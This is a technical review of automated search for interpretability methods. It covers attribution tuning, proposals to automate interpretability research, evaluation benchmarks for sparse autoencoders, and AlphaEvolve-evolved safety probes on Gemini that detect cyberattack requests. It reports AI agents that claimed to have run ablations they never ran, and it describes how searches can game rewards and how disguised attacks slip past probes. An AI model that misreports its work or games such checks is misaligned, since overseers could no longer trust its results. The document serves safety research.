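Each of these searches explains one input and then starts again for the next. More recent image methods work the same way. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes two, LIMA and VPS, that divide an image into regions and search for the most important ones. Tuning the settings of an attribution method comes closer to finding a method, because the tuned settings can be reused on new inputs.

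Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, has many settings to tune. It starts with the network's output score and passes it backward through the layers, dividing each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it. One version, the gamma rule, computes the relevance of neuron j as

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)] · Rₖ

where a is a neuron's activation, w is a connection weight and w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The setting γ controls how much positive contributions count. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of +3 and −1. With γ = 0, they get relevance 1.5 and −0.5. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts double, and the shares become 1.2 and −0.2. As γ grows, the negative contribution disappears.

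In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) divided the layers of the image classifier VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of γ for each group. They tested every combination with and without merging the normalization layers into neighboring layers, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. They scored the heatmaps on faithfulness (how fast the output falls as the highest-ranked regions are blurred), overlap with the labeled object, sparseness, stability under small changes to the image, and dependence on the class being explained.

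Each score favored a different configuration, and these configurations produced visibly different heatmaps. Some patterns were consistent; for example, high values of γ in the early layers improved faithfulness, overlap and sparseness. The team tested the whole grid, so the disagreement cannot be due to a weak search. Choosing a configuration therefore requires deciding which score matters.

The merging step rewrites the network without changing its outputs, yet it raised the faithfulness of one method related to LRP from 0.15 to 0.31 on the classifier DenseNet-121. These explanations therefore partly reflect how a programmer happened to arrange the layers.

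*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to evolving an attribution method. It used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves that distribution toward the best ones. The search tuned one number for each layer of the classifier VGG-16, with 100 candidates per round and up to 300 rounds. It scored candidates on faithfulness, sparseness and stability, using a batch of 64 images. Zhang and colleagues report that the tuned version of one LRP rule beat standard methods on all three.

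There are good reasons to doubt this. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but reports 1.46 for its own method and an even higher 2.24 for LIME. It also compares the tuned rule with a simpler LRP rule but not with the same rule at its default settings, so it is unclear how much the search helped.

When the search optimized sparseness, the heatmaps turned into outlines of objects. Zhang and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the network may recognize objects by their contours. The outlines could equally come from the edge-detector problem mentioned earlier, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Randomizing the network's weights and repeating the test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

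Zhang and colleagues also let the search choose which LRP rule to apply in each layer. This changes the procedure itself, though only by recombining known rules. It did not consistently beat tuning a single rule, which they attribute to the larger search space and the computation required.

The AutoXAI system from *Why Should I Choose You?* combines its scores into one number, which avoids choosing among them but makes the result depend on their weights. In one experiment, it explained a network that predicts diabetes progression from ten patient features. It searched over settings for LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related method based on game theory, including the number of features to show and the number of altered inputs to test. Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to predict promising settings, ran for 25 rounds. The total score weighted stability at 1, fidelity (how well the explanation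 predicts changes in the model's output) at 2, and brevity at 0.5.

The top-ranked explanation was a LIME version that named one feature. It scored 1.023, compared with 1.019 for a three-feature version and 0.963 for a five-feature version. The five-feature version had the best fidelity of the three. Lowering the weight on brevity from 0.5 to 0.45 would put the three-feature version ahead of the one-feature version, and removing brevity from the total would put the five-feature version ahead of both. On a second diabetes dataset, the top-ranked explanation again named one feature. *Why Should I Choose You?* acknowledges that an explanation with few features can hide a model's bias, and advises users to look at explanations of several lengths before choosing one.

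AutoXAI also cut the time for its stability test from 488 seconds to about 1.2 by stopping early and reusing earlier calculations, with only a small change in the measured score.

### Evolving the formulas themselves

A search of research preprints found no direct attempt to evolve attribution formulas, whether by genetic programming (which mutates and recombines formulas) or by program search with a language model. In the closest work, described later, a research agent tried to improve on gradient attribution in tasks with planted rules.

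Attribution research has used genetic programming to produce individual explanations rather than new explanation methods. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) uses it to evolve a formula that imitates a model near one input. The formula is the explanation of the model's prediction for that input, and the procedure that produces it stays fixed.

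In a neighboring field, *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) uses language models to evolve whole programs that estimate how uncertain a model's answer is. Claude models repeatedly exceeded a complexity limit and wrote methods that combined 10 to 30 input features. Standard theory predicts that such methods would overfit, and the paper offers only a conjecture about why they did not. The same kind of search could presumably write attribution formulas, but uncertainty estimates are easier to evaluate than heatmaps because a program can compare them with whether the model's answers were right.

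## The proposal to automate interpretability research, and the tests it needs

The attribution searches above used scores that a candidate can often satisfy for the wrong reasons. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a blog post from 21 March 2025, proposes a different kind of score: how much a method helps with practical tasks whose answers a computer can check. If such a score works, AI systems could do interpretability research themselves, inventing methods and testing them in a loop. The post is on the author page of Jacob Pfau, who works on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute. (The page leaves out the byline, as it does for joint posts, so Pfau probably had a co-author.)

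### The argument for automation

Pfau defines interpretability broadly. It includes any white-box method, meaning one that uses a network's weights or activations, as long as it does better than behavioral methods, which only run the network and look at its outputs. Pfau also assumes AI systems that match research scientists at leading AI companies on well-defined tasks that take a person a month. The argument then has three premises:

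1. A successful new interpretability method would solve some tasks more efficiently than behavioral methods can.
2. Researchers can find a varied set of such tasks without first making progress in interpretability, and use the tasks to define a reward.
3. AI systems can optimize this reward and find methods that also work on new tasks, with progress that depends fairly predictably on computing power.

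One example task is to estimate how well a network would do on a test with the best possible prompt. A behavioral method might have to try thousands of prompts, while a good description of the network's internals might give the answer sooner. Another task is to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the network's performance. An exact calculation for ten examples requires running the network on all 1,024 subsets of them.

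For the second premise, a task should take a lot of computation to solve from behavior alone but little to check, and knowledge of the network's internals should help. Pfau expects about 25 tasks to be enough. Not all of them need to be good, because a task where internals don't help only slows the search down, and a program can drop tasks that are hard to check. Finding the right answer may take a long brute-force calculation, but the same answer can be used to test every candidate method.

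The third premise comes with a protocol. A research agent uses some training tasks to develop a method, which it writes as code. The method reads the network once and stores a description of it, such as a set of circuits or the weights of an SAE. A second agent, which does not change, then attempts held-out tasks with and without this description. For each task, the reward depends on two differences:

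performance gain = score with the method − score without it

computation saved = computation without the method − computation with it

The method's total reward is its average reward over the held-out tasks. The method has to describe the network before the task is revealed, so a probe for one particular property should usually get a low reward.

Pfau also considers a reward based on theory, which the Alignment Research Center is working on. This reward would be a general formula favoring short explanations that leave little of the network's behavior surprising. Pfau thinks the task-based reward is more likely to succeed because it needs no theoretical breakthrough.

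The post also estimates that inventing new approaches to interpretability would require AI that can do work that takes people 40 to 1,000 hours. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days, the post forecasts with 66% confidence that automation will arrive between 2027 and 2030.

### Loopholes and limits

The reward has at least one loophole. It penalizes the computation that the second agent uses on each task, but not the computation used to read the network beforehand. A candidate method could use this earlier phase to run the network on millions of prompts and store the outputs. The second agent would then look up answers instead of calculating them, and the method would receive a high reward without examining the network's weights. One remedy is to give the agent without the method the same amount of advance computation, but let it use only the network's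 inputs and outputs. Pfau suggests penalizing long descriptions to prevent similar failures, which might help here too.

The held-out tasks are also part of the evaluator, so they are not fully held out. In the post's pseudocode, the average reward on these tasks decides which method wins and how the research agent changes. Pfau mentions a separate set of test tasks, but splitting 25 tasks three ways would leave only about eight for the final test.

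Pfau is optimistic about automation but unsure what the search would find, even if it beats every human-designed method. In that case, Pfau puts only a 40% chance on a result that resembles understanding, made up of 5% for a full translation of the network into understandable parts and 35% for a partial one that still recovers much of the network's performance. Another 25% goes to a collection of specialized tools that offer no systematic insight, 15% to behavioral methods winning on every task, and 20% to other outcomes.

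The approach's main limitation is that it may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. Pfau gives the example of finding situations in which a model would behave badly. Another model would have to judge what counts as bad, and a search that optimized the judge's verdict would eventually learn the judge's biases. Detecting a hidden long-term goal is difficult because the training tasks would involve inputs much shorter than the period over which the goal matters, so the stored description might not include it. Pfau is more hopeful about telling deliberate underperformance from random failure, since this seems to depend on the same internal structure as the training tasks. Research that tries to define a concept, such as an AI's willingness to accept correction, has no known score to optimize.

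### Objections from commenters

A commenter from Timaeus, an AI safety research group, asked how the second agent could use a new kind of description if the agent never changes. The author replied that the agent receives the method's code along with the description, and agreed that it should also have limited access to the network.

The same commenter's deeper objection was that the search might automate research into something other than interpretability, because nothing requires the stored description to be readable. The author agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense, but defended the term because the method has to analyze the network's weights and a fixed model has to be able to use the description without learning its structure through training. The free reading phase means the reward doesn't enforce the first condition. The second makes the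 description usable by a language model, which is a weaker requirement than making it understandable to a person.

Another commenter thought that faithfulness, or whether an explanation matches the network's computation, might be easier to automate than comprehensibility. Researchers would still have to confirm that a better score goes with better human understanding. Nobody replied. The objection is serious if the goal is for people to understand networks, but less serious if the goal is a monitor that gives accurate warnings.

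### A proposal built around experts

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, describes a system meant for people who know their own field but not neural networks. A doctor might ask a diagnostic model why it advised against surgery. An agent would choose among existing interpretability tools, investigate, and answer in medical terms. If the doctor objected that the patient's hair color should not matter, the system would permanently change the model's weights and check the result.

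Pfau wants to discover new methods and score them by how much they help an AI agent. Barez wants an agent to learn which existing tools to use, and would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch more errors. Barez argues that a system optimized for accurate predictions could produce explanations that sound right but don't help anyone notice a mistake.

The agenda has its own verification problem. In the hair color example, the system changes the model's weights until an investigator network, which answers questions about the model's activations, reports that hair color has no influence. It then uses the same investigator to check whether the correction worked. The weight changes could have made the investigator's answers wrong without removing the influence of hair color, and this check would not reveal the error. Changing the hair color in patient records and comparing the model's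 advice would be a more independent check.

### Kinds of evaluator

Both proposals depend on finding good tests. The available tests fall roughly into six kinds, though some benchmarks mix them:

| Test | What it measures | What a good score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Known functions | Agreement with a known description | The method can describe functions like these |
| Synthetic features | Recovery of the features that generated the data | The method works if real data have the same structure |
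| Randomization | Difference from the result with random weights | The result depends on training |
| Benchmarks on real networks | Several indirect signs of a good explanation | The method has those signs |
| Downstream tasks | Accuracy or computation saved | The method helps an AI agent with similar tasks |
| Human use | Errors that people catch | The method helps those people with that job |

### Tests with known answers

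*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose workings are known because the researchers built them. Some do arithmetic, some edit strings of letters, and others imitate parts of a language model, for example by returning a high number for words related to plants. The method being tested can run a function on any input but cannot look inside it, and must then describe the function in words or code. The best system, a language model that chose its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure reflects the models of 2023, but the design of the scores is still relevant.

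In FIND, a program that imitates an arithmetic function passes if its normalized squared error is below 0.1 for inputs from −128 to 128. Suppose a function returns its input unchanged, except between 40 and 60, where it returns roughly zero. The program "return the input" misses the exception but has an error of only about 0.04, so it passes. A table of sampled values with straight lines between them would often pass too, without identifying any rule. FIND's task also includes describing such exceptions, but a search that optimized only the code score would get little reward for finding them.

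The test for verbal descriptions has a similar weakness. A language model reads the description and three input-output pairs, then picks the pair that fits, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time. Suppose a function returns a country's capital, except for countries in Asia. If the correct pair is Germany and Berlin, the description "returns the capital" is enough to pick it, even though it omits the exception.

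FIND also tests only behavior. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal computations, so a perfect score on FIND would not show that a method could tell such networks apart.

Published explanations of real networks can also serve as known answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent six circuits that researchers had already analyzed. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments on each component and described its role. GPT-5 then matched the descriptions to the published ones.

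The agent appeared competitive with human experts, but so did a version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Claude could also recall the published analysis of the "Mary and John" circuit, including its components and their roles. To test whether the systems used their evidence, the team mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then dropped sharply. Memory may therefore explain some of the performance, but not all of it.

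The published answers were not always reliable either. Researchers had labeled one component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, that token got the most attention in only 42% of them. A search scored against published explanations could therefore do well by recalling them, and could lose points for correcting them.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need published answers. If two attention heads (components that move information between words) do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. A good grouping therefore puts together heads that can be swapped with little effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping for the "Mary and John" circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28.

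This test is harder to pass by memory alone, but it scores only the grouping, not the descriptions. It could also mislead if some heads barely affect the output. Swapping two such heads changes little whatever they do, so a search could score well by grouping them together.

### Synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers can choose the right answer and generate as many examples as they need. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then counted how many of the true directions each SAE had found.

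In the simplest version, all features were equally common. Three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

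A search that scored SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations could therefore choose one that misses most of the features. Scoring feature recovery directly would fix that problem, but only for synthetic data. TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model. There, partly random versions of TopK were competitive with the fully trained version, as was true of other SAE types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup. More realistic synthetic benchmarks, such as SynthSAEBench, reduce this risk, but a search can still adapt to their designers' assumptions.

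### Randomization tests

A randomization test removes what a network or tool learned in training and checks how much the result changes. Adebayo and colleagues exposed the edge-detector problem in heatmaps with such a test, replacing a classifier's trained weights with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result from Heap and colleagues, that SAEs find features even in language models with random weights.

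Such a test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw a heatmap of pure noise. Its output would change completely when the weights changed, so it would pass. If a search gave more reward for larger changes, this program would score close to the maximum. The search should therefore require every candidate to pass the randomization test, without rewarding candidates for how much their output changes.

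Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. They trained one version with the encoder (the part that decides which features are active) frozen at its random starting weights, and another with the dictionary frozen at its own. In a third version, the dictionary directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. If the standard scores measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than all three.

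Here are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the twelfth layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Dictionary near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Dictionary random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature predicts a property such as a text's sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output and leaves others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians. Another test measured whether a language model could describe the features well enough to predict when they would be active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90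 on this test, and the one with a nearly random dictionary scored 0.88.

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each score, and no baseline is best on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equal.

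The nearly random dictionary scored almost as well when its directions had less room to move from their starting points, so that freedom explains little of the result. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to change. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which left about 10%, lowered the causal editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. A search that optimized these scores could get most of the available reward from SAEs whose directions are nearly random, and the last few points might not come from more meaningful features.

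Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and comparing the scores. This comparison is sensible for a design made by a person, but risky as the reward for a search. Because the baselines are versions of the candidate itself, a search could widen the gap between their scores and the candidate's by finding a design that breaks when part of it is random. Something like this happened by accident in the experiments, where one random-dictionary SAE for the language model Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing. Comparing every candidate with the same fixed baselines would avoid the problem.

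### Benchmarks on real networks

SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs, includes the scores for reconstruction, description, probing and editing. Using several scores makes the benchmark harder to game with a single trick, but Korznikov and colleagues show that the scores can share a weakness. They attribute some of the probing accuracy to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, so a search could raise the score by adding features. The editing test trains a mask that selects which features to change, and this training may make up for poor features.

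MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether methods can locate the components and internal variables behind a network's behavior. Its tests intervene on the network, which gives better evidence about causes than correlations do. But interventions can put a network into states it never reaches in normal use. A search for methods that score well on these tests could therefore favor methods that pick out components whose removal disrupts the network, rather than the components that normally produce the behavior.

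### Usefulness to people

Barez proposes giving experts a set of predictions, some with known errors, and measuring how many errors they catch, how quickly, and how often they wrongly reject a correct prediction. The last measure matters because experts would catch every error if an explanation made them reject every prediction. Barez would compare the agenda's explanations with no explanation, the model's own account of its reasoning, and standard heatmaps. The agenda doesn't report any results yet.

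Barez argues that if an explanation lets an expert find an error that was invisible before, it "captured something real", but an explanation could pass this test without describing how the model works. For example, a second medical model could make its own diagnosis without using the first model's internals, then present the differences as an explanation. Doctors would catch more errors but learn nothing about why the first model made them. The experiment would therefore need an independent second opinion as one of its baselines. The claim that a successful correction proves the system found the right components has a similar problem, because a change elsewhere in the network can sometimes correct the same behavior.

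Human tests are also too slow to score thousands of candidates. Language models can stand in for people, but then a search may find explanations that help only language models.

### How much a computer can verify

Pfau's premise that results can be verified automatically holds for part of the field. A computer can check whether a method predicts a network's behavior with less compute, or finds something that researchers planted. In one of Pfau's examples, a red team hides a backdoor in a model and a blue team has to detect it. Pando, a benchmark described later, uses models with planted decision rules. Researchers can keep making new cases, so a search can't just memorize the answers. If a method is compared with fair behavioral baselines and tested on separate tasks, a high score would be good evidence that it is useful for similar problems.

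The premise fails for the broader claim that an explanation of an ordinary network is correct, because there is usually no known answer to check against and the indirect scores can be high for nearly random features. It also fails when the goal is human understanding, unless people take part in the final test. Planted cases help with hidden goals only if natural hidden goals look similar inside the network, and scores on planted cases can't show whether they do.

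*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which Pfau co-wrote, similarly divides safety research as a whole into "crisp" tasks, whose answers experts can verify, and "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria. Deciding what a white-box measurement implies about a model's safety is fuzzy, and human judgment on such questions can be systematically wrong. Optimizing for human approval would then leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Pfau's earlier post is consistent with this because it limited its claim to objectives that a computer can check, but the paper makes the remaining problem look harder.

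Some of the evidence on automated research fits this distinction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that reduced ten safety failures in language models, but limits its conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. Even checking an agent's report can be difficult. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove parts of a system to see what changes, when their code showed they had not. A program can catch such false claims by rerunning the code, but it is much harder to automate the judgment of whether an honestly run experiment supports the explanation given for it.

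## AlphaEvolve and the design of probes for Gemini

A computer can check whether a tool detects dangerous requests, so this task suits automated search better than most interpretability tasks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to redesign a probe that reads the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and detects prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The resulting probe was considerably better than the starting design and matched the team's best hand-made design.

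### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a program search with a language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
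2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, the user's instructions and any background material.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the user's scoring function on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

Novikov and colleagues used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to occasionally produce better ones. Users can also order tests from easiest to hardest, so that weak programs fail early and take little compute to evaluate.

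The database has to keep some variety, or the prompts would soon contain near-copies of one program. Google DeepMind has not published the details, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains how OpenEvolve, an open-source version, maintains variety. OpenEvolve divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. Each island has a grid whose cells stand for combinations of traits such as complexity. A new program enters an empty cell automatically, but it can replace an existing program only by scoring higher.

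AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code, compared with at most 20 for its predecessor, FunSearch. It needs only thousands of language-model samples instead of millions, and it can spend hours testing each program. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems and improved the best known result on about 20% of them. It also found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists safety measures for advanced AI models among the system's later uses.

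### Probes for very long prompts

A company can have a second language model check every prompt, but this could double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations the first model already computes. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

Long prompts are the main difficulty. A prompt can contain a million tokens, and an attack request may take up only a few of them. Including such prompts in the training data made training 22 times as expensive, so the team wanted a probe they could train on short prompts that would still work on long ones.

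The probe has to turn one activation vector per token into a single score for the whole prompt. The designs compared here first pass each token's activation xⱼ through a small network to get yⱼ = MLP(xⱼ), and then combine the tokens in different ways. EleutherAI's *attention probes* introduces the attention probe as an alternative to simple averaging or using only the last token. In the version that Kramár and colleagues used, the score is a sum of weighted averages:

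f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

Each term in the outer sum is a "head" with two learned vectors. The vector vₕ determines how strongly a token counts as evidence of an attack, and qₕ determines how much weight the token gets. MultiMax, one of the team's own designs, drops the weights and uses only the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Suppose a probe has one head, and a prompt contains one suspicious token with qₕ · yⱼ = 5 and vₕ · yⱼ = 10. Every other token has qₕ · yⱼ = 0 and vₕ · yⱼ = −1. The suspicious token has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and each of the others has a weight of 1.

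| Prompt length | Attention probe | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | −1.0 | 10 |

In the long prompt, the harmless tokens outweigh the suspicious one. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 87.88% of the attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms, as the example would suggest. This contradicts their statement that the probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts.

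MultiMax has the reverse weakness, because a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could get a high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a million-token prompt 63% of the time. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The team chose a compromise design that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, calculates an attention-weighted average in each window, and keeps the highest. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the signal, and a single odd token usually has to outweigh its neighbors to cause a false alarm.

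### What the search optimized

The team gave AlphaEvolve a simple script for an attention probe and ran one large search that tested about 2,500 designs. The evaluator trained each design on short prompts and measured its errors on validation prompts. Gemini did not have to run again because the team had saved its activations to disk.

According to the appendix, the search tried to minimize the largest of five weighted error rates. The table below multiplies each weight by the error rates that the team later published for the starting probe and the final evolved probe:

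| Error | Weight | Starting probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 200 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False alarms on long prompts | 40 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Missed short attacks | 4 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Missed long attacks | 4 | 3.52 | 0.19 |

These numbers are only a rough guide to the search, because the team later retrained the probes on more varied data and chose new alarm thresholds. Still, missed long attacks contribute five times as much as any other error of the starting probe. Since only the largest contribution counted, the search probably couldn't improve its score until it reduced these misses.

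The main text describes the target differently, saying that it left out false alarms on long prompts. Under both descriptions, the target included missed long attacks. The appendix also says that some of the long prompts used in the search came from data that the main experiments reserve for evaluation. The evolved probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search chose its design partly by how well it handled long ones, so its result on long attacks is not a proper held-out result.

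Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected their results much, because the evolved design also did well on different data with a different model, the open model Gemma-2-9B. It performed about as well as the ordinary attention probe on those classification tasks. However, the tasks did not require a probe trained on short texts to handle very long ones, so we can't tell from them whether the long-prompt result is inflated.

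### The evolved probe

The team examined two evolved programs, one from fairly early in the run and one from the end. The early one was a MultiMax probe with a learned weight for each head. The search had started from an attention probe and replaced the average with a maximum, a change the team had also made by hand.

The final program is more complicated. It normalizes the activations and passes them through a small network to get H, then computes

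V = (W₁H) × softplus(W₂H)

h = [maxₜ Vₜ, −minₜ Vₜ]

score = W₃h

The multiplication in the first line is element by element, t runs over the tokens, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices. Softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive, so it acts as a gate that can strengthen or weaken a token's values without changing their sign. The second line takes each feature's highest value across the prompt and its lowest value multiplied by −1. During training, the program penalizes large weights and encourages the directions in W₁ to differ from one another.

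The minimum of V multiplied by −1 equals the maximum of −V, so the second half of h is just another set of MultiMax heads pointing in the opposite directions. Without the gate and the normalization, a MultiMax probe with twice as many heads and a learned weight for each could compute the same score. A head with a negative weight can lower the score when it detects a sign that the prompt is harmless, which plain MultiMax can't do.

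The search therefore rediscovered the main idea and added some details of its own. The team's idea of taking a maximum wasn't new either. Kramár and colleagues point out that text classifiers have long done something similar, and an earlier probe had taken the maximum of a running average. These methods could well have been in the training data of the language model behind AlphaEvolve. The search produced a method, since it changed the recipe, but not a new kind of method.

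### A large gain and a tie

For the final comparison, the team trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting weights, picked the run with the lowest validation error, and evaluated that run on the test prompts.

| Error | Starting probe | Evolved probe | Selected human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 10.07% | 5.37% | 6.71% |
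| False alarms: long prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |
| False alarms: harmless conversations about security | 3.28% | 6.56% | 11.48% |
| Missed: short attacks | 9.98% | 9.74% | 8.58% |
| Missed: long attacks | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 35.91% | 32.05% | 26.25% |
| Missed: attacks disguised with known tricks | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 43.39% | 27.61% | 42.46% |
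| **Weighted test error** | **3.53%** | **2.53%** | **2.64%** |

The team checked whether the differences in the last row were reliable by repeatedly resampling the 100 training runs and picking a winner each time. The evolved probe beat the starting probe in more than 96% of the comparisons. The selected human design beat the evolved probe in 51%, so the two were effectively tied.

Most of the evolved probe's improvement came from long attacks. The share of these missed fell from 87.88% with the starting probe to 4.76%. That drop is too large to be luck, and the hand-made designs that use a maximum also missed few long attacks. The search made almost no difference on short attacks, which the starting probe already handled fairly well.

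Results were mixed in the categories that the search ignored. Misses on disguised attacks rose from 2.40% to 11.28%, and the early evolved program missed 42.28% of them. Using a maximum doesn't make the higher rate unavoidable, since the selected human design also uses one and missed only 2.41%. Part of the difference may come from the probes' different thresholds, because the evolved probe also raised the fewest false alarms on ordinary prompts. The evolved probe did much better than the starting probe on attacks rewritten as stories, which the search also ignored. The increase in false alarms on harmless conversations may mean little, since the published rates fit a sample of just 61 conversations, in which case errors would have risen from two to four.

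The published weighted errors also don't match the stated weights. Kramár and colleagues say they weighted missed attacks by 5, false alarms on ordinary prompts by 50, and false alarms on harmless security prompts by 2, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weights, the starting probe's error would be about 7.3%, and the evolved probe and the selected human design would both have errors of about 4.2%. These two tie under either set of weights, but the size of their improvement over the starting probe depends on which set is right.

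### Choosing the best of 2,500 noisy scores

The best validation error dropped a lot early in the run. Kramár and colleagues believe the search was partly "climbing randomness" at that point, because some random starting weights happen to score better than others. They report that the run closed about half the test-error gap between the starting probe and a perfect one. In the final comparison, the evolved probe's error was only 28% lower than the starting probe's. The two figures use different weights and training data, but the team also says that the test results improved less than the validation curve suggests.

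Luck alone can produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose that K designs are all equally good, with true error μ, and that random variation adds noise with standard deviation e to each measurement. On average, the lowest measured error will be

μ − κ · e

where κ is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. For 2,500 draws, κ is about 3.5. (A common approximation, √(2 ln K), gives 3.96, which is too high.)

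If all 2,500 designs had a true error of 3.5% and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the design with the lowest measured error would appear to have an error of about 1.75%, half its true error.

In practice, some designs really are better than others. Let s be the standard deviation of their true errors. Adapting Hu and Tang's formulas to independent noise, the winner's advantage over the average design is

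apparent advantage = κ · √(s² + e²)

real advantage = κ · s² / √(s² + e²)

The evaluator can reduce the noise by training each design several times and averaging the scores. With s = 0.2 points and 2,500 designs, the results would be:

| Training runs per design | Noise (e) | Apparent advantage | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 0.25 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
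| 25 | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

Averaging lowers the winning design's measured score but improves its true performance, because the search is more likely to pick a design that is actually good. It also takes more compute, so a search with a fixed budget has to trade the number of designs it tests against how accurately it tests each one. These formulas are for candidates drawn all at once, which is not how AlphaEvolve works, so the numbers only illustrate how large the effect can be.

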